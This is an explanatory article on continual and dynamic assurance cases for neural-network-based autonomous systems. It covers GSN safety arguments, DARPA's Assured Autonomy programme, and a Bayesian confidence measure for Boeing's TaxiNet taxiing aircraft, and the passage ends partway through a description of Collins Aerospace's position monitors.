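# Continual and dynamic assurance cases for systems that learn after deployment

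## What an assurance case is and why learning undermines it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some property people depend on. That property is most often safety, and the argument is then called a safety case. Developers usually write the case before the system enters service and submit it to whoever must approve the system. New systems in British defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case for approval, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases*.

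A case written this way describes the system and its surroundings as they were, or as the developers believed they were, on the day of approval. This poorly suits a system with a neural network, because developers retrain networks and no test set covers everything a camera will capture. One response is a dynamic assurance case, in which some part (a piece of evidence, a confidence figure, a risk estimate or the argument itself) changes with data gathered in operation. In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme to build such cases. It used the term "continual assurance" for assurance that engineers give provisionally at design time and then monitor, update and evaluate in operation.

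### A small case, drawn out

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A camera on the wing films the view ahead, a neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the painted centreline, and a conventional controller turns those estimates into steering. The aircraft should stay within 2 metres of the centreline, and it should not veer off the sides of the runway. Safety depends on the second property, and meeting the first makes the second more likely.

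Each of these is a claim, a statement that is either true or false. Nobody can observe in advance that the aircraft will stay on the runway, so a developer breaks that claim into smaller ones that tests can support. A simplified version might have three: the network estimates the offset with a small enough error; given estimates that good, the controller holds the aircraft within 2 metres; and the aircraft stops if the camera images look unlike the network's training images. The argument is the reasoning that connects these claims to the original one. The evidence is whatever supports the lowest-level claims, such as results on test images or records of simulated taxi runs. The context specifies the runways, speeds and weather the claims cover. An assumption is something the developer takes as true without supporting it, for instance that the centreline is visible along the whole runway.

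Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, published the current definition, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3*, in 2021.

| GSN element | Shape | In the taxiing case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The aircraft does not leave the sides of the runway |
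| Strategy (how sub-claims support a claim) | Parallelogram | Argue over each step from camera image to steering |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | The network's results on test images |
| Context | Rounded box | Daylight, dry surface, named runways |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The centreline is visible along the whole runway |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Professional pilots supplied the 2-metre limit |

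A line with a solid arrowhead runs from a claim to whatever supports it. A line with a hollow arrowhead runs from a claim or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. Loops are not allowed, so a claim cannot end up supporting itself.

An assumption applies to the whole branch beneath the element it is attached to. If the assumption about the centreline fails, every claim in that branch loses its support, including claims whose own tests were sound. A tidy diagram does not prove the claims in it. SCSC says explicitly that the notation documents an argument somebody asserts, and that readers must judge for themselves whether the support is adequate.

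### How an accepted case stops holding

Retraining is the most obvious cause. If the developers retrain the taxiing network on extra images of wet runways, the circle in the diagram still refers to test results, but from a network that is no longer on the aircraft. The new network may be better on average and worse in low sun, and the old results can't show whether this is so. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) works through part of a safety case for a self-driving car's object detector. To detect retraining, it proposes checking which software version the car is running and starting a review if nobody has approved that version.

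The surroundings can also change while the network stays the same. An airport might resurface the runway in a paler material, or put up a building that casts a shadow across it. The test results are still true of the network, but the conditions it was tested in no longer exist. For the car, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose measuring light levels, surfaces and colours in the camera images and raising an alarm when these fall outside the range of the test data.

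In other cases nothing has changed, but operation shows that an assumption was wrong from the start. For example, a runway's centreline may stop where another runway crosses. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) shows such an intersection among the anomalies in its taxiing example. For the car, the comparable sign would be that it misses over 10 per cent more pedestrians per 1,000 miles than it did in testing.

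We separate these causes because their remedies differ. After retraining, the developers have to rerun tests, though the argument may not need to change. After a change in the surroundings, they may only need to narrow the context until they have new data. If an assumption was false, whoever approved the case approved an unsound argument. Denney and colleagues even hold that any argument that needs updating after operation was invalid from the start. That seems too strong, because resurfacing a runway this year does not invalidate last year's argument about the runway as it was then.

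A monitor also cannot reliably identify the cause of a problem, so somebody has to investigate. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list several possible explanations for a rise in the car's rate of missed pedestrians, including an environment the developers did not anticipate, a weak subsystem, and a badly chosen alarm threshold.

A slower kind of change comes from operators, which Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call by the established term practical drift. An operator might tolerate a wider offset, or wait longer before disengaging the neural network, to move more aircraft through a large runway in clear weather. When no accident follows, the operator keeps the looser practice and then relaxes another safeguard. The aircraft then operates in ways that the assurance case ruled out, and the absence of accidents hides the added risk.

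### Monitors, backups and barriers

A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether a property, an assumption or an input is within its expected range. In the taxiing aircraft, Asaadi and colleagues model a monitor that detects out-of-distribution images, which are unlike the network's training data. When it detects one, the network's estimate of the aircraft's position is no longer reliable. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the term more broadly, and also count a maintenance record as a monitor if someone checks it for a camera that has gone more than six months without calibration.

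Run-time assurance goes further by letting a trusted monitor overrule an untrusted controller before the controller does harm. The monitor hands control to a simpler backup or stops the machine. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. A supervising controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and halts it at a higher one, and in both states it ignores the operator's commands.

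This helps an assurance case because the safety claim can rest mostly on the monitor and the backup, which engineers can analyse by older methods, and retraining the network disturbs less of the argument. The approach only works if the monitor gets reliable information about the danger. A radiation sensor measures the hazard directly, but a monitor on the taxiing aircraft that got the aircraft's position from the same camera and network would repeat their errors.

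A bow-tie diagram makes it easier to see where such safeguards belong. It traces how threats lead through a hazard to harm and places barriers along the way. In Denney and Pai's diagram for autonomous taxiing, the threats are a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft away from the centreline and centreline markings that are hidden or worn. Both lead to the central event, an offset beyond the permitted limit, which can in turn lead to the aircraft running off the side of the runway. Runtime monitoring, controller failover, redundancy and perception failover are barriers before the central event, and emergency braking is a barrier after it. Each barrier has a probability of working, so the diagram can include numbers that basic GSN has no place for.

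The last piece is the safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. A breach of the threshold casts doubt on that claim. Aviation has long used such indicators, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, brought them to self-driving vehicles. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that the standard divides them into lagging indicators, which count outcomes such as accidents or interventions by a human driver, and leading indicators, which give earlier warning, such as the number of low-confidence classifications. Denney and Pai also attach an amount of exposure to each indicator, for instance no more than one runway overrun in a million taxi operations. A small fleet might never taxi enough to test that figure directly, so in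 practice assurance depends heavily on the leading indicators and on whether they predict the outcome.

### The 2015 proposal

Safety cases have long had to be revised. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* notes that standards required revision but gave little advice on how to do it, and that one change to a case can set off a "ripple effect" of others. Denney, Pai and Habli later added a plan for using operational data to drive the revision. Their four-page conference paper, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), used an aviation example to set out principles and a lifecycle.

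According to Herd and colleagues, one principle was to proactively compute confidence in the safety of ongoing operations and update the reasoning about it, and another was to be more formal. The lifecycle had four stages, including identifying the sources of uncertainty in the case and analysing operational data to update confidence in the affected claims. Monitoring therefore had to cover the parts of the argument that its writers were least sure of, as well as the machine's condition.

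The paper proposed a framework and listed the elements a formal version would need. Nine years later, Denney and Pai credit it with first suggesting a link between safety monitoring and actions that modify the argument. They also find that such approaches can indicate which parts of an argument have failed but leave implicit how much the risk has changed, and that they give limited guidance on maintaining justified confidence in operation. An engineer would still have had to decide what the failure meant for the aircraft and how to rewrite that part of the argument.

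### When the case changes, and what changes in it

In later work, Denney and Pai distinguish updates made during missions, which they call the inner loop, from those made between missions, the outer loop. Only software can act quickly enough during a taxi run, so updates made then must be computable by software. Asaadi and colleagues would wait until the aircraft has stopped to change the argument, because they see arguments as mainly a way to convince people.

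Between missions, people can review the records. In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's procedure, a responsible organisation collects the monitors' readings, and a breach triggers an assessment of which claims it affects. Engineers may then add a rebuttal to the case, for example that a second sensing system still detects the pedestrians the first one misses. If they have no rebuttal, they restrict where or how fast the vehicle may go, or ground the fleet, and revise the case to show the restriction.

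The release of a new model is a third occasion for updating the case, and usually requires more work. Abeywickrama and colleagues call this work evolution-time assurance. In their scheme, developers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then plan new proofs, simulations or reviews for the last two groups, using cost estimates they attached to the claims at design time. The problem that prompts an update may be found on an earlier occasion. For example, engineers might discover a false assumption during a taxi run, impose a temporary restriction that evening, and fix the problem with a retrained network months later.

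On any of these occasions, it matters whether the update changes a number attached to a claim or the argument itself. Asaadi and colleagues compute a probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. This probability can fall from one moment to the next, and the aircraft can stop as a result, but the claim, its sub-claims and the reasoning between them stay as the approver read them. To change the argument, engineers must edit the diagram. They might add a claim about runway intersections, supported by new tests, or limit the context to runways with an unbroken centreline.

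Some schemes fall in between, changing a claim's status but not its wording or its place in the argument. Denney and colleagues attach conditions to items of evidence, for example that a network's inputs still resemble its training data, and colour the evidence green, orange or red as live data come in. The colours spread upwards through the argument, and under the stricter of their rules one red sub-claim turns its parent red. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose to mark a claim as reopened when confidence in it drops below a minimum, 0.95 in their example, and to hold it for review.

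Updating a number is much easier to automate, and probably easier for a regulator to accept, since the regulator can examine the rule for updating it once, in advance. But a number can be updated only if someone has already written the claim it belongs to. If the case has no claim about intersections, a monitor may still notice the strange images there and stop the aircraft, but it will keep stopping aircraft there until a person works out what the argument left out. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, finds that quantitative methods for assessing confidence have been unable to account for the dynamic parts of a case, and that little is known about whether practitioners use these methods. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a study of robots that work alongside people, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) report that practical applications of dynamic safety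 cases also remain scarce.

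## What DARPA's Assured Autonomy program asked for and delivered

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017, two years after Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases. Part of the motive was the time and money that testing requires. One way to show that a driverless vehicle is safe enough is to run it until there is enough data to compare its accident rate with human drivers'. DARPA (2017) cited studies suggesting that this would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, and thought simulation gave very little confidence about rare, severe accidents. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), the programme manager's briefing for prospective bidders, used figures from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which put the requirement at 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

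DARPA's alternative was to state the safety goals explicitly, collect evidence that the system meets them, and keep checking that evidence once the system is in use. The programme's web page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines continual assurance as covering both safety and functional correctness, and continuing "as the system and its environment evolves".

The definition calls for updates but does not specify whether they change a number or the argument. It also covers two different kinds of system, because DARPA defined a learning-enabled component broadly enough to include both an image classifier that engineers train once and a controller that keeps learning in operation. The controller is much harder to assure because nobody can test next month's version in advance.

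### Four technical areas

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas. Teams in one area, Design for Assurance, were to build tools to verify and test systems containing neural networks. Much of the evidence from such tools is conditional, meaning that it supports a claim only while stated conditions hold. For the taxiing aircraft, an analysis might show that the controller keeps it within 2 metres of the centreline as long as the network estimates the offset to within half a metre. That result is of little use in operation unless something on the aircraft checks the condition.

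The teams in Assurance Monitoring and Control were to write monitors to check the conditions from the design teams, and to detect when the environment had drifted from the training data.

Both groups then passed their evidence to the Dynamic Assurance teams, who had to combine it into one assurance case and help install that case on the vehicle. Neema wanted the case to have a formal semantics, meaning precise rules that software could use to work out whether the argument is valid and how much confidence it deserves. He also wanted algorithms that could do this at scale during operation. Software could do the "online evaluation" he asked for by recomputing each claim's status without rewriting the argument.

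Companies in the fourth area, Integration and Experimentation Platforms, supplied the vehicles and test problems and ran the demonstrations. DARPA barred them from winning work in the other areas so that no company would evaluate tools it had been paid to write.

Neema illustrated the plan with an autonomous ship. In the first phase, a simulated ship would recognise other vessels and follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. By the third phase, a physical stand-in for the ship would trail an evading vessel while learning how both craft move, and the teams would have an assurance case for the pursuit.

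The teams described their part in similar terms. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes a plan to reassess the level of assurance when a design-time assumption fails, and then either inform the user or change the system's behaviour. In *Tools for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai of Vanderbilt University aimed to formalise safety arguments so that software could evaluate them dynamically. HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, won a contract of nearly $10 million in May 2018. The Pentagon's award notice, which appears in HigherGov's federal contract listing *FA875018C0092*, lists creating dynamic assurance cases and evaluating them online as part of the work.

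### The targets

Neema's briefing gave figures for three phases, which were to last 18, 15 and 15 months and end with a demonstration in 2022.

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that design tools can analyse | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
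| Monitoring overhead | None given | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence evaluated dynamically | None given | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 of baseline | 0.01 of baseline | 0.001 of baseline |

DARPA labelled these figures as being for "illustration purposes" and told bidders to propose quantitative metrics suited to their own approach. The figures therefore indicate the agency's ambitions, and a team that fell short of 1,000 items did not necessarily miss a target it had promised to meet.

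The target for dynamic assurance is based on the number of items of conditional evidence, but Neema did not define an item, so a team could presumably have raised its count by dividing one condition into several. More importantly, no target measured whether the re-evaluated case was right, so a system could evaluate 1,000 items on time and still report high confidence just before an accident.

The target for physical trials was the most ambitious, since it implied only 10 to 100 trials by the end. Even 100 independent trials without a failure would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent, which is far too high a limit for an aircraft. Almost all the assurance would have to come from models, proofs and monitors, so it is odd that the targets included no test of how far people could trust those.

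### The first-phase demonstrations

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three demonstrations, on an aircraft, a military ground vehicle and an underwater vehicle.

Boeing provided a small test plane and a simulator, and teams from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT provided the assurance tools. According to DARPA, the tools detected an obstacle while the plane taxied, and a safety routine steered the plane around it. When noise or an obstruction spoiled the camera feed, the routine stopped the plane until it could safely continue. Both responses are examples of run-time assurance.

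Collins Aerospace also ran the taxiing system with a simulated defect in its learned component, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists an assurance case among the parts of that demonstration. The team used a tool called Resolute to build the case, which was tied to a model of the system's architecture. But Cofer credits the run-time architecture with keeping the aircraft safe, and does not describe any change to the case while the aircraft taxied.

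HRL worked with an Army research centre to test the ground vehicle, a light off-road Polaris MRZR. HRL first used its tools to find situations where the learned system might misbehave, then confirmed in simulation that these led to unsafe behaviour. On the real vehicle, a verified method sorted laser-ranging points into ground and not-ground so that the vehicle could drive around obstacles. HRL's toolkit also had a "dynamic assurance monitor", which measured how far the vehicle departed from its mathematical model. DARPA does not report what this monitor detected during the drive.

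Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on the underwater vehicle, which had to inspect seafloor infrastructure without a prior map, monitoring its operating conditions and replanning as it went. DARPA reports that the vehicle needed significantly less time and energy and did in one mission what would typically take several, but these performance gains are little evidence of assurance.

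DARPA described monitoring in all three cases, but it gave clear examples of a monitor detecting a fault and triggering a response only for the aircraft. It did not mention an assurance case in any of them, let alone one that changed during a run. A press release is weak evidence on this point, since a team may have evaluated an assurance case without DARPA mentioning it. But the taxiing work of Asaadi and colleagues, which the programme also funded, points the same way. In 2020 they left the use of their probability in dynamic updates to future work.

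Neema said that important work remained before any of these technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. He wanted the second phase to cover more hazards, handle environmental change better and improve responses to contingencies.

### Collision avoidance in flight

Boeing's later work moved from taxiing to avoiding other aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a neural network that plans a route around one intruding aircraft and back to the original course. Boeing trained the network by trial and reward over about a million simulated encounters and, with DARPA funding, demonstrated it live on a Cessna Caravan near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021.

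In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98 per cent of the time. Most of the failures began with the intruder already too close. Osipychev and colleagues considered the failure rate relatively high and concluded that the system also needed an assurance monitor. They had done all the training before the flight, so the test covered only a fixed network and could not show how an assurance case would be kept current for a component that learns during flight.

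*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the safety layer Collins built for the collision-avoidance demonstration. The layer predicted both aircraft's paths, assessed plans from the network and a backup planner, and chose between them. Collins also tested it with a deliberately defective network and with a moving weather cell in the way.

Collins and Boeing researchers analysed the network formally and found that it did not turn away from an incoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. A finding like this should reopen a claim in an assurance case, but Cofer presents it as a verification result and does not describe anyone revising a case because of it.

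### What the public record shows

DARPA's most useful summary of the programme's results is in its 2022 call for proposals for the successor programme, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*. The agency credits Assured Autonomy with verification tools, monitors and recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. It describes the framework as a way to argue, with evidence, that engineers have identified the major hazards and adequately dealt with their causes, which is also what an ordinary safety case does. DARPA does not mention updating the case while the system is operating, and gives no figures for conditional evidence, monitoring overhead or trials saved.

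This statement predates the end of the programme. HigherGov lists September 2024 as the end date for HRL's contract, more than two years later than planned, and a 27 per cent increase in the contract's potential value.

No final technical report on the programme appears to be public. The Pentagon's technical archive has undated slides, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, whose abstract lists tools, workshops, publications and a competition for neural-network verification. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), an entry from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), repeats the original goal but gives no results. No public source reports that a team evaluated even 10 items of conditional evidence on a moving vehicle, or that the programme met its other targets for dynamic assurance.

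Teams may have reported such results to DARPA privately, and the figures were only illustrations. But an outside engineer cannot tell from the public record whether a case with 1,000 monitored conditions is practical or how often it would raise false alarms.

### The tools and the successor programme

DARPA promised publicly available tools for commercial and defence use, and the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *Continual Assurance of Learning-Enabled, Cyber-Physical Systems (LE-CPS)* repeats the promise. According to the briefing charts, the programme released its toolbox through an online research community and planned a second release through the Pentagon's AI centre. One of the larger tools is a Vanderbilt toolchain that tracks the data and experiments behind each network and builds an assurance monitor to accompany it, as Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues describe in *Assurance-based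 Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*.

Vanderbilt later applied the idea to software development. *Developing and Maintaining the Assurance of Software with Open-Source Components* (Karsai, 2024) presents tools that record the links from a requirement through design and code to a test result and the claim it supports. When a developer changes something, the tools trace which claims the change might affect. In the paper's example, which Karsai calls a notional use case, an underwater vehicle gets a new sonar for inspecting pipelines. Engineers must then revise its safety argument during development, before the new version goes to sea.

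Denney and Pai work on assurance cases at NASA's Ames Research Center, which has a tool called AdvoCATE for writing them. In *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, Brat reports that the centre extended AdvoCATE to use safety cases in operations, and lists Boeing, DARPA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) among the organisations the tool has reached. The FAA's interest in the tool does not mean the regulator has accepted a dynamic case made with it.

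DARPA (2022) announced ANSR that June, again under Neema. In its call for proposals, DARPA gave two reasons for changing direction. First, engineers had become better at finding defects in learned components, but could repair them only by retraining, which might not work. Second, monitors and fallbacks kept a vehicle safe, but it could fall back so often that it failed to complete its mission. The taxiing aircraft that stops at every unfamiliar intersection has the same problem. DARPA now wanted algorithms that combine neural networks with explicit knowledge and rules, hoping they would fail less often and be easier to analyse.

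Dynamic assurance had its own technical area in 2017. In the 2022 call, DARPA mentioned "dynamic assurance case technology" as one of several methods bidders might use, alongside model checking and runtime risk assessment. DARPA asked bidders to work out where a system's behaviour is assured and to estimate the risk elsewhere, so that operators know about that risk.

ANSR went further than the 2017 targets in one respect, because DARPA planned for a separate team to attack the systems and test whether the claims in their assurance cases held up. The program was scheduled to run for 48 months from January 2023 and end with live exercises in which an autonomous system would survey a dense city. Collins did choose to pursue the earlier idea, and Cofer lists a "dynamic assurance case approach to hybrid AI" among the methods in Collins's ANSR project.

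## A taxiing aircraft that reports its confidence in staying on the runway

Several Assured Autonomy teams worked on Boeing's taxiing aircraft and built different safeguards around the same kind of neural network. Asaadi and colleagues built the safeguard closest to a dynamic assurance case. Their software computes the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the runway's centreline as it taxis. They call this an assurance measure, which is the probability, computed in operation, that a stated safety or performance property holds.

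### From the camera to the steering

A neural network called TaxiNet reads the wing camera's images, each 360 by 200 pixels. It has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. It outputs two numbers, the cross-track error and the heading error. The cross-track error is the horizontal distance from the nose wheel to the centreline, with a sign to show left or right. The heading error is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. Boeing trained the network on images with known answers, and it does not learn while the aircraft taxis.

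Both numbers go to a PID controller, a standard device that here computes a steering command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Engineers know how to analyse such controllers, but the controller cannot detect a bad estimate. If TaxiNet places the aircraft on the centreline when it is really 3 metres to the left, the controller will keep steering straight ahead.

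For this reason, the property concerns the true offset, regardless of the network's estimate. Asaadi and colleagues write it as |CTEa| < 2 m, where CTEa is the actual cross-track error. Other teams used different limits for the same system. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), which describes work by a team at Berkeley, Boeing's main requirement was 1.5 metres. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) give the example that the offset should not exceed 2.5 metres for more than 10 time steps. A high probability of being within 2 metres gives no assurance about a 1.5-metre requirement, so anyone reusing the measure has to check which limit the assurance case states.

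### Estimating an offset that the aircraft cannot measure

In this design, nothing on the aircraft measures the true offset directly, so the software infers it with a dynamic Bayesian network, a statistical model unrelated to neural networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the ones that point to it. The dynamic kind repeats the diagram for successive moments, called time slices, and adds arrows from each slice to the next.

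| Variable | Observed? | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| True offset | No | Nine ranges, divided at 0.28, 0.85, 1.43 and 2 m on each side and ending at the runway's edges |
| TaxiNet's estimate of the offset | Yes | Six ranges, divided at 0 and at 1 and 2 m on each side |
| TaxiNet's estimate of the heading error | Yes | Three ranges, divided at 3° on each side |
| Camera image | Yes | Pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 |
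| Out-of-distribution flag | Yes | Yes or no |

The calculation first projects the aircraft's position forward from the previous slice. Three arrows lead from that slice to the current true offset. One comes from the previous true offset, because a moving aircraft has inertia, and two come from TaxiNet's previous estimates, because the controller used them to steer. These three variables have 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 combinations, and for each one the model needs nine probabilities, one for each range the aircraft might now be in. Asaadi and colleagues fitted these probabilities to simulated taxi runs, initially assuming that all nine ranges were equally likely.

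Next, the model uses the current image. In earlier work, the same researchers had estimated TaxiNet's errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, but this takes too much computation for images. They replaced it with 280 decision trees. Each tree sorts an image through a series of simple tests, and together the trees give a probability for each of the nine ranges. The trees are in effect a second, simpler learned component that makes a separate estimate of the aircraft's position from the same image TaxiNet uses.

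When the out-of-distribution flag is raised, the image is no longer good evidence of the aircraft's position. Asaadi and colleagues added the flag to their model because the earlier work had found that unfamiliar images could mislead TaxiNet, although Boeing's design did not show whether the aircraft had a detector for them.

The result is a probability for each of the nine ranges. Seven of them lie within 2 metres of the centreline, and the assurance measure is the sum of those seven probabilities. If the two outer ranges have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, for example, the measure is 0.95, close to the value in the scenario Asaadi and colleagues illustrate.

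The software forecasts about two seconds ahead by repeating the projection for six more steps of 0.33 seconds. The probabilities should spread out with each step because there are no new images to narrow them. The researchers based the two-second period on how long the aircraft would take to leave the side of the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit, given the runway's dimensions and the maximum taxiing speed.

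Engineers have long estimated positions with Kalman filters, which are a special case of this kind of model. A Kalman filter assumes that a sensor's errors follow a bell curve of constant width. This assumption fits cameras poorly because one image may show a clear centreline and the next may show a shadow. The decision trees allow the uncertainty to vary from image to image.

The ranges in the table stop at the runway's edges, so the model cannot represent an aircraft that is already on the grass. It computes confidence in the 2-metre limit, which only indirectly supports the claim that the aircraft stays on the runway.

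### Stop, slow down or continue

Software cannot act on a probability without a threshold. Under the rule that Asaadi and colleagues adopted, the claim fails when the probability of being 2 metres or more from the centreline reaches 0.3:

P(|CTEa| ≥ 2 m) ≥ 0.3 → the claim does not hold.

The aircraft can therefore continue with a 29 per cent chance that it is over the limit. This can be acceptable because an aircraft 2 metres off the centreline usually still has a good deal of runway beside it. The researchers relied on their industrial partners' engineering judgement to set the figure, balancing the risk of running off the runway against the risk of stopping too often.

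The software then commanded the aircraft to stop, slow down or continue, based on the thresholds and a simple model of how likely the aircraft was to leave the runway, given the measure and the aircraft's current state. The 2020 paper does not give the exact mapping from probabilities to commands, so an outsider cannot work out when the aircraft would slow down and when it would stop. Boeing also asked for the measure to be computed at a second offset, 1.43 metres, to help integrate it into the aircraft's systems. A display also showed the measure to the safety observers.

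Under the 0.3 rule, the claim can still hold when the model has no useful information, which is exactly when one would want the aircraft to stop. The model spreads its probability evenly when its inputs are unlike the data used to build it, and Asaadi and colleagues count this as an advantage. But seven of the nine ranges are inside the limit, so an even spread gives the two outer ranges a total of 2/9, or about 0.22, which is below 0.3. At the 1.43-metre offset, four ranges are outside and the total would be 0.44, so the second offset, the decision trees or the flag might still slow the aircraft. The paper does not discuss the problem.

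### The test results

Asaadi and colleagues tested the model in a commercial flight simulator, which records the true offset. They varied the weather (clear or overcast) and the time of day (from 07:30 to 14:00) and kept the taxiing speed constant. They built the model from about 37,000 images and tested it in conditions that had not been used to develop either it or TaxiNet.

The test compared two verdicts on whether the aircraft was within 2 metres. The system's verdict came directly from TaxiNet's estimate, and the model's came from the 0.3 rule. Sensitivity is the share of cases within the limit that are classified correctly, and specificity is the same share for cases beyond the limit. Low specificity is the dangerous failing because it means that many cases beyond the limit are classified as within it.

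| TaxiNet trained on | Tested in | System alone: sensitivity | System alone: specificity | Model: sensitivity | Model: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear at 07:30 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear at 10:15 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast at 07:30 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast at 12:15 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
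| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear at 11:45 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

They also list a sixth test, of the second network in clear weather at 07:30, with "NA" among the results.

The most revealing result is for "Overcast at 12:15pm", where TaxiNet was used under cloud after being trained only in clear weather. Its sensitivity was 1, but a system that always reported the aircraft as within 2 metres would score the same. TaxiNet almost always did so, and its specificity of 0.01 means that it missed 99 per cent of the cases in which the aircraft was over the limit. Suppose the aircraft is within the limit in 1,000 images and beyond it in 100. TaxiNet alone would catch one of the 100 violations and raise no false alarms, while the model would catch 99 and raise 200 false alarms.

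That trade-off is good for safety, but 200 false alarms in 1,000 images is a lot. If the software assessed an image every third of a second and the errors were evenly spread, there would be a false alarm about every 1.7 seconds, and the aircraft would make little progress. Slowing down before stopping would help only a little.

The test in clear weather at 11:45 is in some ways more worrying, because the second network missed 80 per cent of the violations even though it had trained on this kind of weather. The model missed 20 per cent, which is much better but still poor for a safeguard. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that TaxiNet's estimates may be biased in these conditions, and say they are "cautiously optimistic" that the model represents the system reasonably well.

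These results measure yes-or-no verdicts after the threshold is applied. They do not show whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the aircraft is within 2 metres in about 95 per cent of the cases where the measure is 0.95. A model can sort cases well even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. Calibration matters for an assurance case because an engineer who attaches the figure 0.95 to a claim is relying on the number itself. The paper also gives no separate score for the two-second forecast.

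### What the simulator left out

Clear or overcast skies between 07:30 and 14:00 make up a small part of what an airport camera would film. TaxiNet was trained on a finite set of images, as *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out, but real images vary widely with light, weather and camera imperfections. Good results in a few simulated conditions cannot show how the model would perform in others. They also cannot give an error rate for a year's service, because the researchers chose the conditions rather than sampling them in proportion to how often they occur.

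The Berkeley team searched a wider range of conditions for failures. The taxiing scenario in Torfah and colleagues' paper covers the hours from 06:00 to 18:00, with rain in a third of the runs, and starts the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. Searches of this kind exposed various failures in TaxiNet. The team traced their causes and retrained the network on synthetic images, which eliminated several of them. Torfah and colleagues also note that a small patch of skid marks might upset the estimates only briefly, while a long stretch could produce a series of errors that takes the aircraft off the runway. None of the tests by Asaadi and colleagues singled out rain or skid marks.

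The simulator also supplied the true offset, which may not be available on a real aircraft. Without an independent measurement of the offset, nobody can tell from a day's taxiing whether the model's probabilities were right.

Boeing has continued to test automated taxiing on a real aircraft. It joined the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in a project to try out future requirements for machine learning on a taxiing system whose learned part detects objects and markings. Boeing (2025) describes demonstrations with a Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California, in which pilots sat at the controls but were largely hands-off while engineers sent taxiing instructions from a trailer. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that these demonstrations were part of the EASA project. In its account, Boeing gives no error rates, does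 not mention an assurance measure, and says its engineers were still analysing the data. The project explores what a regulator should require and does not amount to a regulator accepting a system.

### Checking the camera against other instruments

Asaadi and colleagues' model takes the camera image and TaxiNet's estimates as inputs. Torfah and colleagues suggest that a monitor for TaxiNet might do better to avoid both the images and the network's output, and to use reliable data such as the weather and the time of day. They simulate many taxi runs, label each stretch according to whether the aircraft soon strays too far, and train a monitor to predict this from the conditions. Such a monitor would still work if the camera failed, but it could respond only to conditions somebody had thought to include.

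Collins Aerospace measured the aircraft's position by other means. In its design for the same aircraft, which Cofer presented in 2020, three monitors each estimate the offset from the centreline with conventional algorithms:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity readings to track how far the aircraft has moved sideways. The software prefers this estimate.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
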